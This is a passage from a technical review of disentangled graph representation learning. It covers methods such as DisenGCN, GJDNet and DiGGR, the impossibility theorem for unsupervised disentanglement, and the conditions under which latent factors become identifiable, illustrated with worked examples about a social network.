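Routing is still in use. *GJDNet* projects node features into $K$ subspaces and compares neighbours within each, much as DisenGCN does, but it aims to defend a classifier against someone who tampers with the graph. It builds on the observation that attackers tend to link dissimilar nodes in graphs where similar nodes usually connect, and similar nodes in graphs where they usually don't. A false edge corrupts the whole of a single shared representation, but with separate subspaces it should affect only those in which the false neighbour resembles the node.

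This works only if the weights get close to zero, which isn't guaranteed, as the floor on DisenGCN's weights shows. GJDNet therefore adds a filter that measures how lopsided the similarities in a neighbourhood are and suppresses outliers, since a few extreme values can dominate a normalised average. The classifier then encloses each class in a sphere and treats nodes outside all spheres as suspicious. GJDNet reasonably includes the attacker's changes among the latent factors, but it is designed to produce correct labels under attack. A subspace that mixed work and family would serve that purpose just as well if it kept false neighbours out.

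*Boundary Embedding Shaping with Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Graph Structural Disentanglement* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "disentanglement" in a narrower sense, to mean separating what determines a node's class from the noise introduced by its neighbourhood. Its module, added to an existing GNN, identifies nodes near the border between classes, for example those where more than half of the nearest neighbours in the representation belong to another class. A contrastive loss then pulls these nodes towards others with the same label and pushes them away from the rest. Chen and colleagues also state conditions under which such a loss isolates the class-determining part as a block. The factors inside that block may remain mixed, so if Anna's class depended on both work and family, the loss would not encourage the model to separate the two.

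### What each objective rewards

Researchers also choose the settings outside the objective without using the true factors. Ma and colleagues selected the number of channels and layers by accuracy on held-out labels. Guo and colleagues fixed the number of channels at four for all three citation networks, for simplicity, and tuned the weights of their extra terms for accuracy. A search for accuracy would discard a setting that gave purer channels but slightly worse predictions. In the table, DVGA is the variational version of the disentangled graph auto-encoder, and BES is the boundary method of Chen and colleagues.

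| Method | What it splits | What keeps the parts apart | Supervision | Does the objective refer to true factors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisenGCN | Each node's neighbourhood, into K channels | Separate projections, and neighbour weights that add up to one | Node labels | No |
| IPGDN | The same | The same, plus a squared covariance between channels | Node labels | No |
| FactorGCN | The edges, into weighted copies of the graph | A discriminator that predicts each copy's number | Task labels | No |
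| LGD-GCN | Each node's representation, into K channels | A separate cloud for each channel and a determinant term | Node labels | No |
| DGCL | A whole graph's representation, into K channels | Separate networks and a matching game per channel | None (altered copies of the graph) | No |
| NED-VAE | A whole graph's representation, into node, edge and joint variables | Restricted inputs and an independent reference distribution | None (reconstruction) | No, but the wiring limits which type of factor two of the groups can hold |
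| DVGA | Each node's representation, into K channels | A discriminator on the projections and a decoder that compares nodes channel by channel | The graph's own links | No |
| GJDNet | Each node's neighbourhood, into K subspaces | Separate projections and a filter on neighbours | Node labels | No |
| BES | What determines the class, from neighbourhood noise | Attraction within classes and repulsion between them | Node labels | Only through the class label |

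## Why data alone do not fix the factors

Almost none of the objectives in the table above refers to the true factors. This wouldn't matter if only one set of factors could have produced the data, because a model that fitted the data well would then have to find that set. This uniqueness is called identifiability. Each model has its own factors and its own rule for turning them into data. The factors are identifiable if any two models of the same kind that produce exactly the same distribution of data must also have the same factors, apart from harmless differences.

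*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) treats differences in the order of the factors and the scale of each one as harmless, and Moran and Aragam's definition of disentanglement allows the same differences. The sum-and-difference channels in Anna's network differ from the work and family factors by more than order and scale. If the channels fit the data as well as the work and family factors do, the factors are not identifiable.

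### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such rivals always exist when the factors are independent and nothing else restricts the model. Suppose there are $d \ge 2$ factors with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

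$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, a change in any one of the original factors changes every one of the new ones.

Now suppose some process turns $z$ into data $x$. A second process could start from $\hat z = f(z)$, undo $f$, and then continue as the original does. Both processes give the same distribution of $x$, so $x$ alone doesn't determine which one is real. But a representation that matches the factors of one process mixes the factors of the other. More data would not help, because the result holds even with infinitely many observations, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

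The proof constructs $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which spreads it evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve.
3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. Independent standard bell-curve variables remain so under this operation, because their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin.
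4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat every factor separately, so all the mixing happens in step 3.

In Anna's network, $w$ and $f$ already follow the standard bell curve, and only step 3 remains. (Here $f$ is again the family factor.) A turn by 45 degrees gives

$$c_1 = \frac{w-f}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{w+f}{\sqrt 2}$$

which are the earlier tilt and sociability channels in reverse order. Since $c_1^2 + c_2^2 = w^2 + f^2$, the density is unchanged. Suppose a person has on average $10 + 3w$ links to colleagues and $10 + 3f$ to relatives. The rival process produces the same averages as $10 + 3(c_1+c_2)/\sqrt2$ and $10 + 3(c_2-c_1)/\sqrt2$.

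Choosing the simpler description would select the wrong factors here. The website stores only bare edges, and the expected total number of links is $20 + 3(w+f)$, or $20 + 3\sqrt2\,c_2$. For link counts alone, the description with a single sociability factor is therefore simpler than the first description.

The theorem doesn't depend on the bell curve, which only makes the example easier. For instance, if two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a person might have values (0.84, 0.84). Step 2 gives about (1, 1), the 45-degree turn gives (0, 1.41), and converting back gives (0.50, 0.92). If the second factor drops to 0.16, the same steps give (0.92, 0.50). Changing one true factor therefore changes both rival factors, yet across the population the rivals are independent and evenly spread, like the originals.

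The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a field to show why dropping the independence assumption doesn't help by itself. One can describe the ball's position by its distances from two adjacent sides of the field, or by its distance and angle from a fixed point. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, only the first pair is independent, so requiring independence gives a reason to choose that pair. Dropping the requirement removes that reason.

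The theorem does not restrict $x$, so $x$ can be a whole graph. For example, the theorem applies directly to NED-VAE within each of the model's three groups of variables.

### Twelve thousand image models

Locatello and colleagues also checked how much this matters in practice. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven image datasets with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. For each method and dataset, they tried six strengths of the method's extra training term, each with 50 random seeds, which determine the starting weights, among other things. They evaluated the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six scores, including MIG and DCI.

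On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. Depending on the seed, a run with a poor setting could score higher than a run with a good one.

The study also found no reliable way to pick the good models without knowing the factors. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, had no clear relation to the scores. The study then took the best setting from one case and reused it in another. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score also differed, which is little better than chance.

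The methods only partly met even the weaker goal of uncorrelated parts. Stronger penalties generally made the parts less dependent on one another in random draws from the encoder, but more dependent in the encoder's means, which researchers normally use as the representation. The exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered over 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

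These percentages should not be applied to graphs. None of the models was a GNN, and each image was a separate draw with its own factor values, whereas a social network is usually a single sample in which every edge depends on two people. Many graph methods also train on labels. Still, the study is a good reason to be wary of a graph paper that presents one trained model with clean-looking channels, since another seed might have produced different ones.

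### Turning every node vector

Graphs have their own ambiguities. In a latent position model, each node has a hidden vector, and the probability of an edge depends on the vectors at its two ends. Agterberg, Tang and Priebe (2020), in *On Two Distinct Sources of Nonidentifiability in Latent Position Random Graph Models*, point out that any transformation that leaves all these probabilities unchanged also leaves the graph's distribution unchanged. If the probability is the inner product of the two vectors, applying any one rotation to all the vectors is such a transformation.

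Give one person the vector (1, 0) and another (0.6, 0.8), with work as the first coordinate and family as the second. Their inner product is 0.6, so they are linked with probability 0.6. A 45-degree turn takes the vectors to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99), and the product is

$$0.71 \times (-0.14) + 0.71 \times 0.99 \approx 0.6$$

as before. The first person used to be all work and no family and now has equal amounts of both, and no observation of the network could reveal which version is right. Knowing every edge probability exactly wouldn't help either. If the probability depends on the distance between the vectors, one can also shift all of them by the same amount.

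This ambiguity is harmless for many purposes, but it becomes a problem when someone assigns meanings to individual axes. *A statistical interpretation of spectral embedding* (2017) notes that rotations preserve the distances between points, so an analyst who only wants to group similar people gets the same groups. In models that count certain coordinates negatively in the product, even the distances are ambiguous.

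The decoder of the disentangled graph auto-encoder partly restricts which axes the model can learn. A rotation that mixes channels does not change the decoder's inner-product term, but it generally changes the other term, the maximum over channels, so some axes fit the data better than others. Whether those axes match the real generative factors depends on whether sharing one factor is really enough to link two nodes.

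### Splitting a sum of graphs

A second ambiguity arises when the stored network is a sum of hidden graphs, such as a work graph plus a family graph. For example, four people might form a ring with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. Each hidden graph could contain two opposite edges, with 1–2 and 3–4 as married couples and 2–3 and 4–1 as business partners. Or each could contain two adjacent edges, with person 2 as the employer of persons 1 and 3, and person 4 as their landlord. Both pairs of hidden graphs add up to the same ring.

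There are seven ways to divide these four edges into two non-empty groups. There are 90 ways to divide Anna's six edges into three non-empty groups, one for each reason, and only one of them puts Ben with Carla, Dev with Elif, and Femi with Grace.

Kaiser, Patwardhan and Radicchi (2022), in *Multiplex reconstruction with partial information*, studied this problem for two hidden layers. In one experiment, they generated layers of 100,000 nodes that were random except for the number of links each node had. Their classifier used these numbers for both layers to assign every edge to a layer. When each node had the same number of links in both layers, the classifier did no better than random guessing. It did best when nodes with many links in one layer had few in the other. So if sociable people have both more colleagues and more relatives, link counts do little to help distinguish ties between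 colleagues from ties between relatives.

Real layers usually differ in other ways, such as their communities, but researchers have to tell the method which difference to look for. In networks of genetic interactions and scientific collaborations, Kaiser and colleagues reached 70% accuracy once they supplied the true layer for 10% of the edges. Results for a brain network and a transport network were weaker. *Reconstruction of multiplex networks via graph embeddings* (2023) warns that researchers must choose their hypotheses about the hidden layers deliberately before using its method.

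A loss that only makes the parts distinguishable doesn't supply such a hypothesis. This applies to FactorGCN's discriminator and to *Learning Disentangled Representations in Signed Directed Graphs without Social Assumptions* (2023), which trains a similar classifier to predict each channel's index.

### What DisenGCN's convergence theorem covers

Ma and colleagues prove a theorem about neighbourhood routing, but it does not guarantee that routing finds the real factors. The theorem concerns a statistical model of one node's neighbourhood, in which every neighbour $v$ has one hidden reason $r_v$ for its link, and all $K$ reasons are equally likely beforehand. The neighbour's description in channel $r_v$ follows a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere, centred at $c_{r_v}$. Its descriptions in the other channels are spread evenly over the sphere, since they carry no information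 about the link.

Ma and colleagues show that routing is an expectation-maximisation algorithm for this model. Computing the weights estimates the hidden reasons, and moving the centres improves the fit given those estimates. Each round makes the observed descriptions at least as probable as before, and because this probability has an upper limit, it settles. (The argument doesn't rule out settling at a local peak.)

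But the "observed" data in this theorem are the descriptions $z_{v,k}$, which the network computes with its own learned projections $W_k$. The theorem takes these descriptions as given. Routing converges in a trained network whose projections isolate work and family, in another whose projections isolate sociability and tilt, and in an untrained network with random weights. An identifiability result would have to start from the stored features and edges and show that only the right projections can account for them.

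The statistical model also fits DisenGCN imperfectly. It assumes an even spread over the sphere, which includes vectors with negative entries, but ReLU never produces negative entries. The routing weights are thus the probabilities of each reason under a model that assumes a distribution the network's descriptions cannot have.

### What training labels can and cannot fix

The impossibility theorem applies to learning without labels, but DisenGCN is trained with labels, which restrict the representation. If Anna's profession depends on $w$, a network that loses all information about $w$ will predict badly, and training will correct this.

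Labels don't determine where the network stores that information. DisenGCN's last layer multiplies the combined channels $y$ by a matrix $V$ and adds a constant. For any rotation $R$,

$$V y = (V R^\top)(R y)$$

so a network with rotated channels and a correspondingly adjusted last layer makes identical predictions. DisenGCN can't produce every rotation, because its channels have length one and no negative entries, but these restrictions have nothing to do with work or family in particular.

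How much the labels help identify the factors also depends on the task. A network trained to predict profession does not need to keep $f$, except where family is evidence about work. If the task were to predict who has many contacts, the label would depend on $w + f$, and the most convenient channel would encode sociability. Training on two tasks, one for each factor, would require the network to preserve both factors, but not in separate channels.

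Even labels for the factors themselves don't guarantee disentanglement. We can train one part of the representation to predict work and another to predict family, but *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that on correlated and noisy data the parts can still share information. The work part may store family ties because they help to predict work. Under extra assumptions, *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) finds that for one class of models, labels with far fewer dimensions than the true factors can be largely enough to identify them.

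### Correlated factors

Under the impossibility theorem, the right factors and some wrong ones fit the data equally well. When the real factors are correlated but the model assumes they are independent, some wrong factors fit the data better than the right ones.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated. A model that represented them with two independent variables would generate tall people with tiny feet about as often as if the two traits were unrelated. The training data contain few such people, so the model would fit poorly. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a model with independent latent variables can match such data perfectly only if those variables mix the factors.

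In the town of family firms, suppose $w$ and $f$ have a correlation of 0.6. Their sum has variance 3.2 and their difference 0.8, and for bell-curve variables the two are independent. The channels

$$c_1 = \frac{w+f}{\sqrt{3.2}}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{w-f}{\sqrt{0.8}}$$

are therefore independent standard bell-curve variables, and a penalty on total correlation is zero for them. For the true factors it is $-\tfrac12 \ln(1 - 0.6^2) \approx 0.22$. The penalty thus rewards the network for abandoning a perfect match.

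Träuble and colleagues found this pattern in a study of 4,260 models. They correlated one pair of factors in each image dataset and measured how entangled that pair was in the trained models, where higher scores mean more mixing.

| Correlated pair | No correlation | Weak | Medium | Strong | Other pairs (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.08–0.09 |
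| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Two directions of movement (MPI3D) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large in the first dataset and small in the other two. In strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one latent variable typically varied along the line where size and angle increase together, and another varied across that line, much like sociability and tilt. Träuble and colleagues also warn that standard scores over all factors can fail to reveal this problem, because the other pairs of factors may be well separated.

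Correlated factors seem to cause fewer problems when the method doesn't require independence. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replaced that requirement with a weaker one and improved on existing methods by over 60% in some settings. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) has no independence penalty, and its DCI score on Shapes3D fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when one to three pairs of factors were correlated.

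Among the graph methods, the objection applies most clearly to NED-VAE and to models with a working independence penalty. IPGDN's penalty is meant to do the same thing, but it compares coordinates within one person's representation, so its effect on factors that are correlated across people is harder to predict. The objection does not apply to DisenGCN, which has no independence penalty, but the earlier objections do.

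### Why recovery may still succeed

As Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, the impossibility theorem covers arbitrary generative processes, and real ones are not arbitrary. Real data may have structure that the right model can exploit, and some models may naturally recover the true factors. Variational autoencoders often score far above chance. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) reports an average MIG on Shapes3D of 0.60 for the β-VAE and 0.06 for an ordinary autoencoder.

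Variational autoencoders tend to align their latent axes with the directions in which the data vary most, as in principal component analysis. They do this even though rotating the latent variables changes neither the fit to the data nor the standard normal reference distribution. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) traces the alignment to a design choice made for convenience. The encoder adds separate noise to each latent variable, so it can selectively reduce the noise in an important direction only if that direction lies along an axis.

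Zietlow and colleagues tested whether the success depends on the data. They kept the factors the same but altered every image slightly, by an amount that depended on its factors, so that the directions of greatest local variation no longer lined up with the factors. The β-VAE's MIG fell from 0.60 to 0.09, while random noise of the same size left it at 0.66. A method that doesn't use a variational autoencoder did not get worse (0.44 before, 0.47 after). The preference is real, but it leads to the right factors only when the data happen to suit it. In Anna's network, if work and family have equally large effects, nothing in a linear model of this kind favors one set of axes over another.

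Researchers still disagree about how much such preferences can achieve. *Disentangling Granularity* (Chen, Xiang and Wang, 2025) says the bias that makes these models work is still elusive. Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that factors are identifiable, even when dependent, if each changes the data in a direction at right angles to the others and some further conditions hold. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also replaces independence of the factors with a condition on how they act. These results are consistent with the theorem because they add assumptions that it leaves out.

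Routing likewise depends on whether neighbours with similar features are connected for similar reasons. If Anna's colleagues have similar job descriptions and her cousins have similar surnames, clusters of similar neighbours are a good guide to work and family. If the features mostly record age and home town, routing may sort her neighbours into old and young instead.

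## Which added assumptions make the factors recoverable

Every positive result avoids the impossibility theorem by giving up some generality. Some restrict how the factors vary across people, some restrict how the factors act on the network, and others use extra data, such as observations of the same network before and after a factory closes.

### Heavy-tailed factors in a linear model

Nobody could detect the rotation in Anna's network because $w$ and $f$ follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). No other distribution causes this problem. James Clerk Maxwell published a theorem in 1860 showing that independent variables keep the same joint distribution under every rotation only if they are Gaussian.

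Rohe and Zeng (2020) show in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that the choice of rotation is arbitrary if the factors are Gaussian but can be meaningful otherwise. Their result settles an old dispute. Since the 1930s, psychologists have extracted factors from test scores and rotated them until they were easy to interpret, often with a 1958 procedure called Varimax. Statisticians objected that every rotation fits the data equally well, so the chosen one can't mean anything.

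For example, suppose $w$ and $f$ are independent, and each is 1 for a tenth of the population and 0 for everyone else. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the sociability channel $c_1 = (w+f)/\sqrt2$ and the tilt channel $c_2 = (w-f)/\sqrt2$. Someone with only the work factor gets (0.71, 0.71), and someone with only the family factor gets (0.71, −0.71). So if $c_1$ is 0.71, $c_2$ must be 0.71 or −0.71; if $c_1$ is 0, $c_2$ must also be 0. The rotated channels are uncorrelated but dependent, so a model that requires independent factors can rule them out.

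Varimax finds the right axes through kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for the bell curve and higher for distributions with heavier tails. Let $e_w$ and $e_f$ be the amounts by which the two factors exceed 3. If both factors have variance 1 and one turns them by an angle $\theta$, the excesses of the two resulting channels add up to

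$$(e_w + e_f)(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$$

Varimax chooses the rotation that maximizes the total excess kurtosis along the axes. For two factors with an exponential distribution, each has an excess kurtosis of 6, so the total is 12 at the true axes and 6 after a 45-degree turn. For Gaussian factors, the total is 0 at every angle. For factors spread evenly over an interval, each has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and the total rises from −2.4 at the true axes to −1.2 at 45 degrees. Varimax would then choose axes 45 degrees away from the true ones, although other methods of independent component analysis can handle this case.

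Rohe and Zeng apply the idea to networks in which the expected adjacency matrix is

$$\mathbb{E}(A \mid Z) = Z B Z^\top$$

Each row of $Z$ contains one person's factors, and $B$ sets how strongly each pair of factors promotes links. Linked people don't have to be similar, as they do in routing. For example, $B$ can make people with a high landlord factor likely to link to people with a high tenant factor.

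The theorem assumes that people are independent draws from one distribution, that the factors are independent, and that each factor has a kurtosis above 3. Under some further conditions on tails and noise, principal component analysis followed by Varimax recovers every person's factor values, up to the order and sign of the factors, as the network grows. A single network is enough because each person counts as one draw.

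Varimax needs factors with a kurtosis above 3, and sufficiently sparse factors meet this requirement. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment has a kurtosis above 3 if it equals zero with a probability between 5/6 and 1. A yes-or-no factor meets the requirement only if fewer than 21% or more than 79% of people have it. Skew alone is not enough, since a factor that 30% of people have is skewed but has a kurtosis of about 1.8.

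An analyst can partly check the assumption by plotting the estimated factors in pairs. Sparse factors produce streaks that point away from the origin, and the right rotation aligns these streaks with the axes. A round cloud suggests that no rotation should be interpreted. The change from streaks to a round cloud is gradual, and *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) studies when Varimax still works as the excess kurtosis shrinks or the number of factors grows.

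The result applies to some standard network models. In the overlapping blockmodel, people belong to several groups independently, so the model meets the conditions if the groups have suitable sizes. In the basic stochastic blockmodel, each person belongs to exactly one group, which makes the factors dependent, but Rohe and Zeng show that the method still works without the step that subtracts averages. Mixed-membership models violate independence because each person's membership shares add up to one.

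The recovery theorem doesn't cover the neural methods in this field, because they are nonlinear. The impossibility proof converts any distribution to a bell curve and then rotates it, and a nonlinear network can make that conversion but a linear model can't. The recovery theorem also excludes correlated factors, such as work and family in the town of family firms. Its guarantee for noisy networks requires the average number of links per person to grow faster than $(\log n)^{11.1}$. This condition concerns growth, so nobody can check it on a single network, but for a million people the expression is already in the trillions.

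### Non-negative factors

Many network models require factors to be zero or positive, which seems natural for something like involvement in a club. This rules out most but not all rotations, because rotating the vectors usually makes some values negative.

Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, include an example that translates easily into a social network. Six people belong to four clubs, and for every pair of people we know how many clubs they share. Two different membership lists give exactly the same numbers:

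| | Club 1 | Club 2 | Club 3 | Club 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
| Second list | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

Under both lists, the pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 share no club, and every other pair of people shares one. No club appears on both lists, even though half of the entries in each membership table are zero.

Gillis and Rajkó study when one can recover a single factor, even if the others remain ambiguous. Written for a network with $r$ factors, where $M = ZZ^\top$ has rank $r$, their main theorem guarantees that column $k$ of $Z$ is unique up to scale and position if two conditions hold:

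- At least one person has factor $k$ and no other factor.
- Among the people whose value for factor $k$ is zero, the table of values for the other factors has rank $r-1$. In other words, these people must differ enough that none of the other factors is a weighted sum of the rest.

The clubs meet the rank condition, but every member belongs to more than one club. If a seventh person joined only club 1 on the first list, the theorem would guarantee that club 1 can be recovered.

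A column cannot be identified if it is positive for everyone who has a positive entry in some other column. For example, if everybody with family ties also has work ties, one can subtract a small multiple of the family column from the work column without making any entry negative, and adjust the other side of the factorisation to compensate.

### DiGGR's Gamma factors

Hu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Generative Graph Representation Learning*, use non-negative factorisation to argue that their method, DiGGR, partly identifies its factors. DiGGR gives each node $u$ a positive value $z_{uk}$ for each factor and models the number of interactions between two nodes as a Poisson count with mean

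$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_k\, z_{uk}\, z_{vk}$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the overall activity of factor $k$. The prior for every $z_{uk}$ is a Gamma distribution with shape 1. DiGGR then uses these values to split the graph into $K$ parts, hides some node features in each part, and trains a GNN to reconstruct them.

For identifiability, Hu and colleagues require a node with only one factor, as Gillis and Rajkó do. But they replace the rank condition with a simpler one, that column $k$ has at least $r-1$ zeros. This is too weak, as a case with five people and three factors shows (all $\gamma_k$ are 1):

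| Person | Work | Family | School | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Rival 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.91 | 0.91 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 2.12 |

The work column meets both of DiGGR's conditions, because person 1 has only the work factor and the column has two zeros. But the work factor can't be recovered from the means. The rival factors give the same mean as the original factors for every pair (8 for persons 4 and 5, for example), yet no rival column is a multiple of the work column. This happens because persons 2 and 3 are identical, so the family and school values among people without work ties have rank 1 instead of 2.

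The Gamma prior has a more basic problem, because it never produces an exact zero. Hu and colleagues argue that a shape of 1 concentrates probability near zero, but a Gamma distribution with shape 1 is the exponential distribution, and at the scale they normally use, half of its values are above 0.69. DiGGR's encoder also outputs only positive values, so every column is positive for every node, which violates the necessary condition. Rotating all the vectors by a small enough angle keeps every value positive and leaves the Poisson means unchanged.

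How much this matters depends on the size of the network. With two factors and 1,000 people, somebody will probably have about a thousand times as much of one factor as of the other, which limits the rotation to roughly a twentieth of a degree. So an approximate version of the claim might well hold if the means were known exactly. But the data contain only edges, so the means are not known exactly, and with more factors, people who have almost entirely one factor become much rarer.

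Rohe and Zeng's theorem suggests a better argument for the prior. Independent Gamma variables with shape 1 have a kurtosis of 9, so in a linear model their distribution alone would fix the rotation. Hu and colleagues don't use this, since their argument replaces the random factors with their averages, which discards the shape of the distribution. The kurtosis argument would also need adapting, because the chance of at least one interaction is approximately linear in the mean only when the mean is small. Any such guarantee would apply to $z$, but the representation DiGGR passes to a classifier comes from a separate GNN.

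The experiments don't settle whether DiGGR's Gamma prior helps recover the real factors. Hu and colleagues cite a table of disentanglement scores on Cora as support for the prior, but the two versions of DiGGR in that table differ in their reconstruction loss, not their prior. In a separate test, they replaced the probabilistic factors with an ordinary softmax and measured how much the resulting groups of nodes overlap, where 1 means complete overlap. DiGGR's groups overlapped much less than the softmax version's on two of seven datasets (0.35 against 1.00, and 0.24 against 0.94). On the other five, DiGGR's overlap was between 0.76 and 0.95, and the softmax version had less overlap on two of them. Low overlap shows that the groups differ from each other, but not that they match the real factors.

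### An observed auxiliary variable

Extra data can make the factors recoverable when assumptions about a single distribution cannot. Suppose the website records which of two towns each person lives in. In the first town, $w$ has variance 4 and $f$ has variance 1, and in the second town the variances are swapped. Within each town the two factors are independent. The covariance of the sum and difference channels is half the difference between the variances of $w$ and $f$, which is 1.5 in the first town and −1.5 in the second. Pooling the towns cancels these covariances, so the channels look uncorrelated, but analysing each town separately shows that they are dependent. With a linear mixture, two such towns are enough to determine the axes, even if all the factors are Gaussian.

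Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) extended this to nonlinear mixtures in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. Their identifiable variational autoencoder replaces the fixed reference distribution $p(z)$ with $p(z \mid u)$, where $u$ is an observed variable such as a time, a place or a class. The factors must be independent once $u$ is known, and $u$ must change their distributions in enough different ways. If each of $d$ factors has a normal distribution whose mean and variance both depend on $u$, this takes at least $2d+1$ different values of $u$. Under some regularity conditions on the mixture, the model then recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.

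Graphs often come with variables that could serve as $u$, such as timestamps, regions or node types. NED-VAE doesn't use one, because its reference distribution is the same for every graph. DisenGCN is trained to predict class labels, but it doesn't impose a different factor distribution on each class. Even if it were rebuilt around $p(z \mid u)$ with the class label as $u$, the theorem requires 17 values of $u$ for eight factors of this kind, and Cora has only seven classes. The theorem also assumes that observations are independent, and the nodes of a single network are not.

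### Factors that act on different parts of the data

In a town of family firms, work and family may still be dependent even after we account for every recorded variable. *Mechanistic Independence* avoids this problem by defining factors through their effects. Its simplest criterion requires that different factors change different coordinates of the data. Suppose the website stored separate counts of each person's messages with colleagues and with relatives, and $w$ affected only the first count and $f$ only the second. The sum-and-difference channels would each affect both counts, so a model restricted to separate effects couldn't use them, whether or not $w$ and $f$ are correlated.

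The theorem has three main requirements. The learned decoder must satisfy the same restriction as the real process, both must be smooth and locally invertible, and no true factor may split into parts with separate effects. The model then recovers the factors up to order and an invertible transformation within each one. If a factor consists of several numbers, those numbers may remain mixed with each other.

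A weaker criterion lets two factors affect some of the same coordinates, as long as neither factor's set of affected coordinates contains the other's. With this criterion, the theorem needs further conditions on the model, including that the learned factors affect no more coordinates in total than the true ones do.

Edges alone rarely satisfy either criterion. In a network where the chance of a link between Anna and Ben is $w_A w_B + f_A f_B$, a change in Anna's $w$ affects the link whenever $w_B$ isn't zero, and a change in her $f$ affects it whenever $f_B$ isn't zero. The weaker criterion would need some people with work ties and no family ties, and others with family ties and no work ties. This is close to the necessary condition for non-negative factors, but stricter, because the pattern must hold for all values the factors can take. The zeros would therefore have to come from the process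 that generates the network, not from which people happen to be in it.

NED-VAE comes closer than the other graph methods to meeting the strict criterion, because its node and edge groups, $z_f$ and $z_e$, have separate effects by construction. However, its joint group, $z_g$, can affect everything that the other two do. Without $z_g$, the model's structure would meet the criterion, but the model could no longer represent a factor such as download volume.

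### Recovering variables and recovering causes

Causal representation learning tries to recover which factors influence which others, in addition to the factors themselves. These influences are usually drawn as a directed graph without cycles. The nodes of this latent causal graph are factors such as work and family, rather than the people in the data's network.

Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the other. Suppose an analyst has measured $w$ and $f$ perfectly and finds that they are standard bell-curve variables with a correlation of 0.6. The analyst still can't tell whether work influences family ties or the reverse, because

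$$f = 0.6\,w + \text{noise} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w = 0.6\,f + \text{noise}$$

produce the same distribution, with a noise variance of 0.64 in each case. The opposite failure occurs when the analyst knows that $w$ influences $f$ but has only a mixture of the two in place of $f$.

Data from several environments, such as different towns or periods, can help with both. If the mill closes and family life stays the same, only the mechanism behind $w$ changes. In the sum-and-difference description, the same event changes both channels, as Anna's retirement did. Assuming that such events alter few mechanisms at a time therefore favours the true factors. Moran and Aragam give the example of genetic experiments that switch off one gene at a time and compare the treated cells with untreated ones.

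How much one can recover depends on the type of intervention. A hard intervention cuts a factor off from its causes, while a soft one changes how the factor responds to them but keeps the connection. Suppose that $w$ influences $f$, so that $f = h(w) + \text{noise}$. The mixture $\hat f = f + w$ follows an equation of the same form, with $h(w) + w$ in place of $h(w)$, so a soft intervention that changes $h$ or the noise gives no reason to prefer $f$ over $\hat f$. A hard intervention that makes $f$ independent of $w$ gives a reason to prefer $f$, because $\hat f$ still depends on $w$.

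*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves what can be recovered without hard interventions or knowledge of which factors changed. It allows any smooth, invertible mixture and assumes that each factor equals a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. With enough variation across environments, it recovers the whole causal graph, but each recovered factor may still be mixed with any direct causes that also directly cause everything the factor causes. In the example, $w$ is recovered without mixing, but $f$ may still contain $w$. This would fail Moran and Aragam's definition of disentanglement even though every causal arrow is correct.

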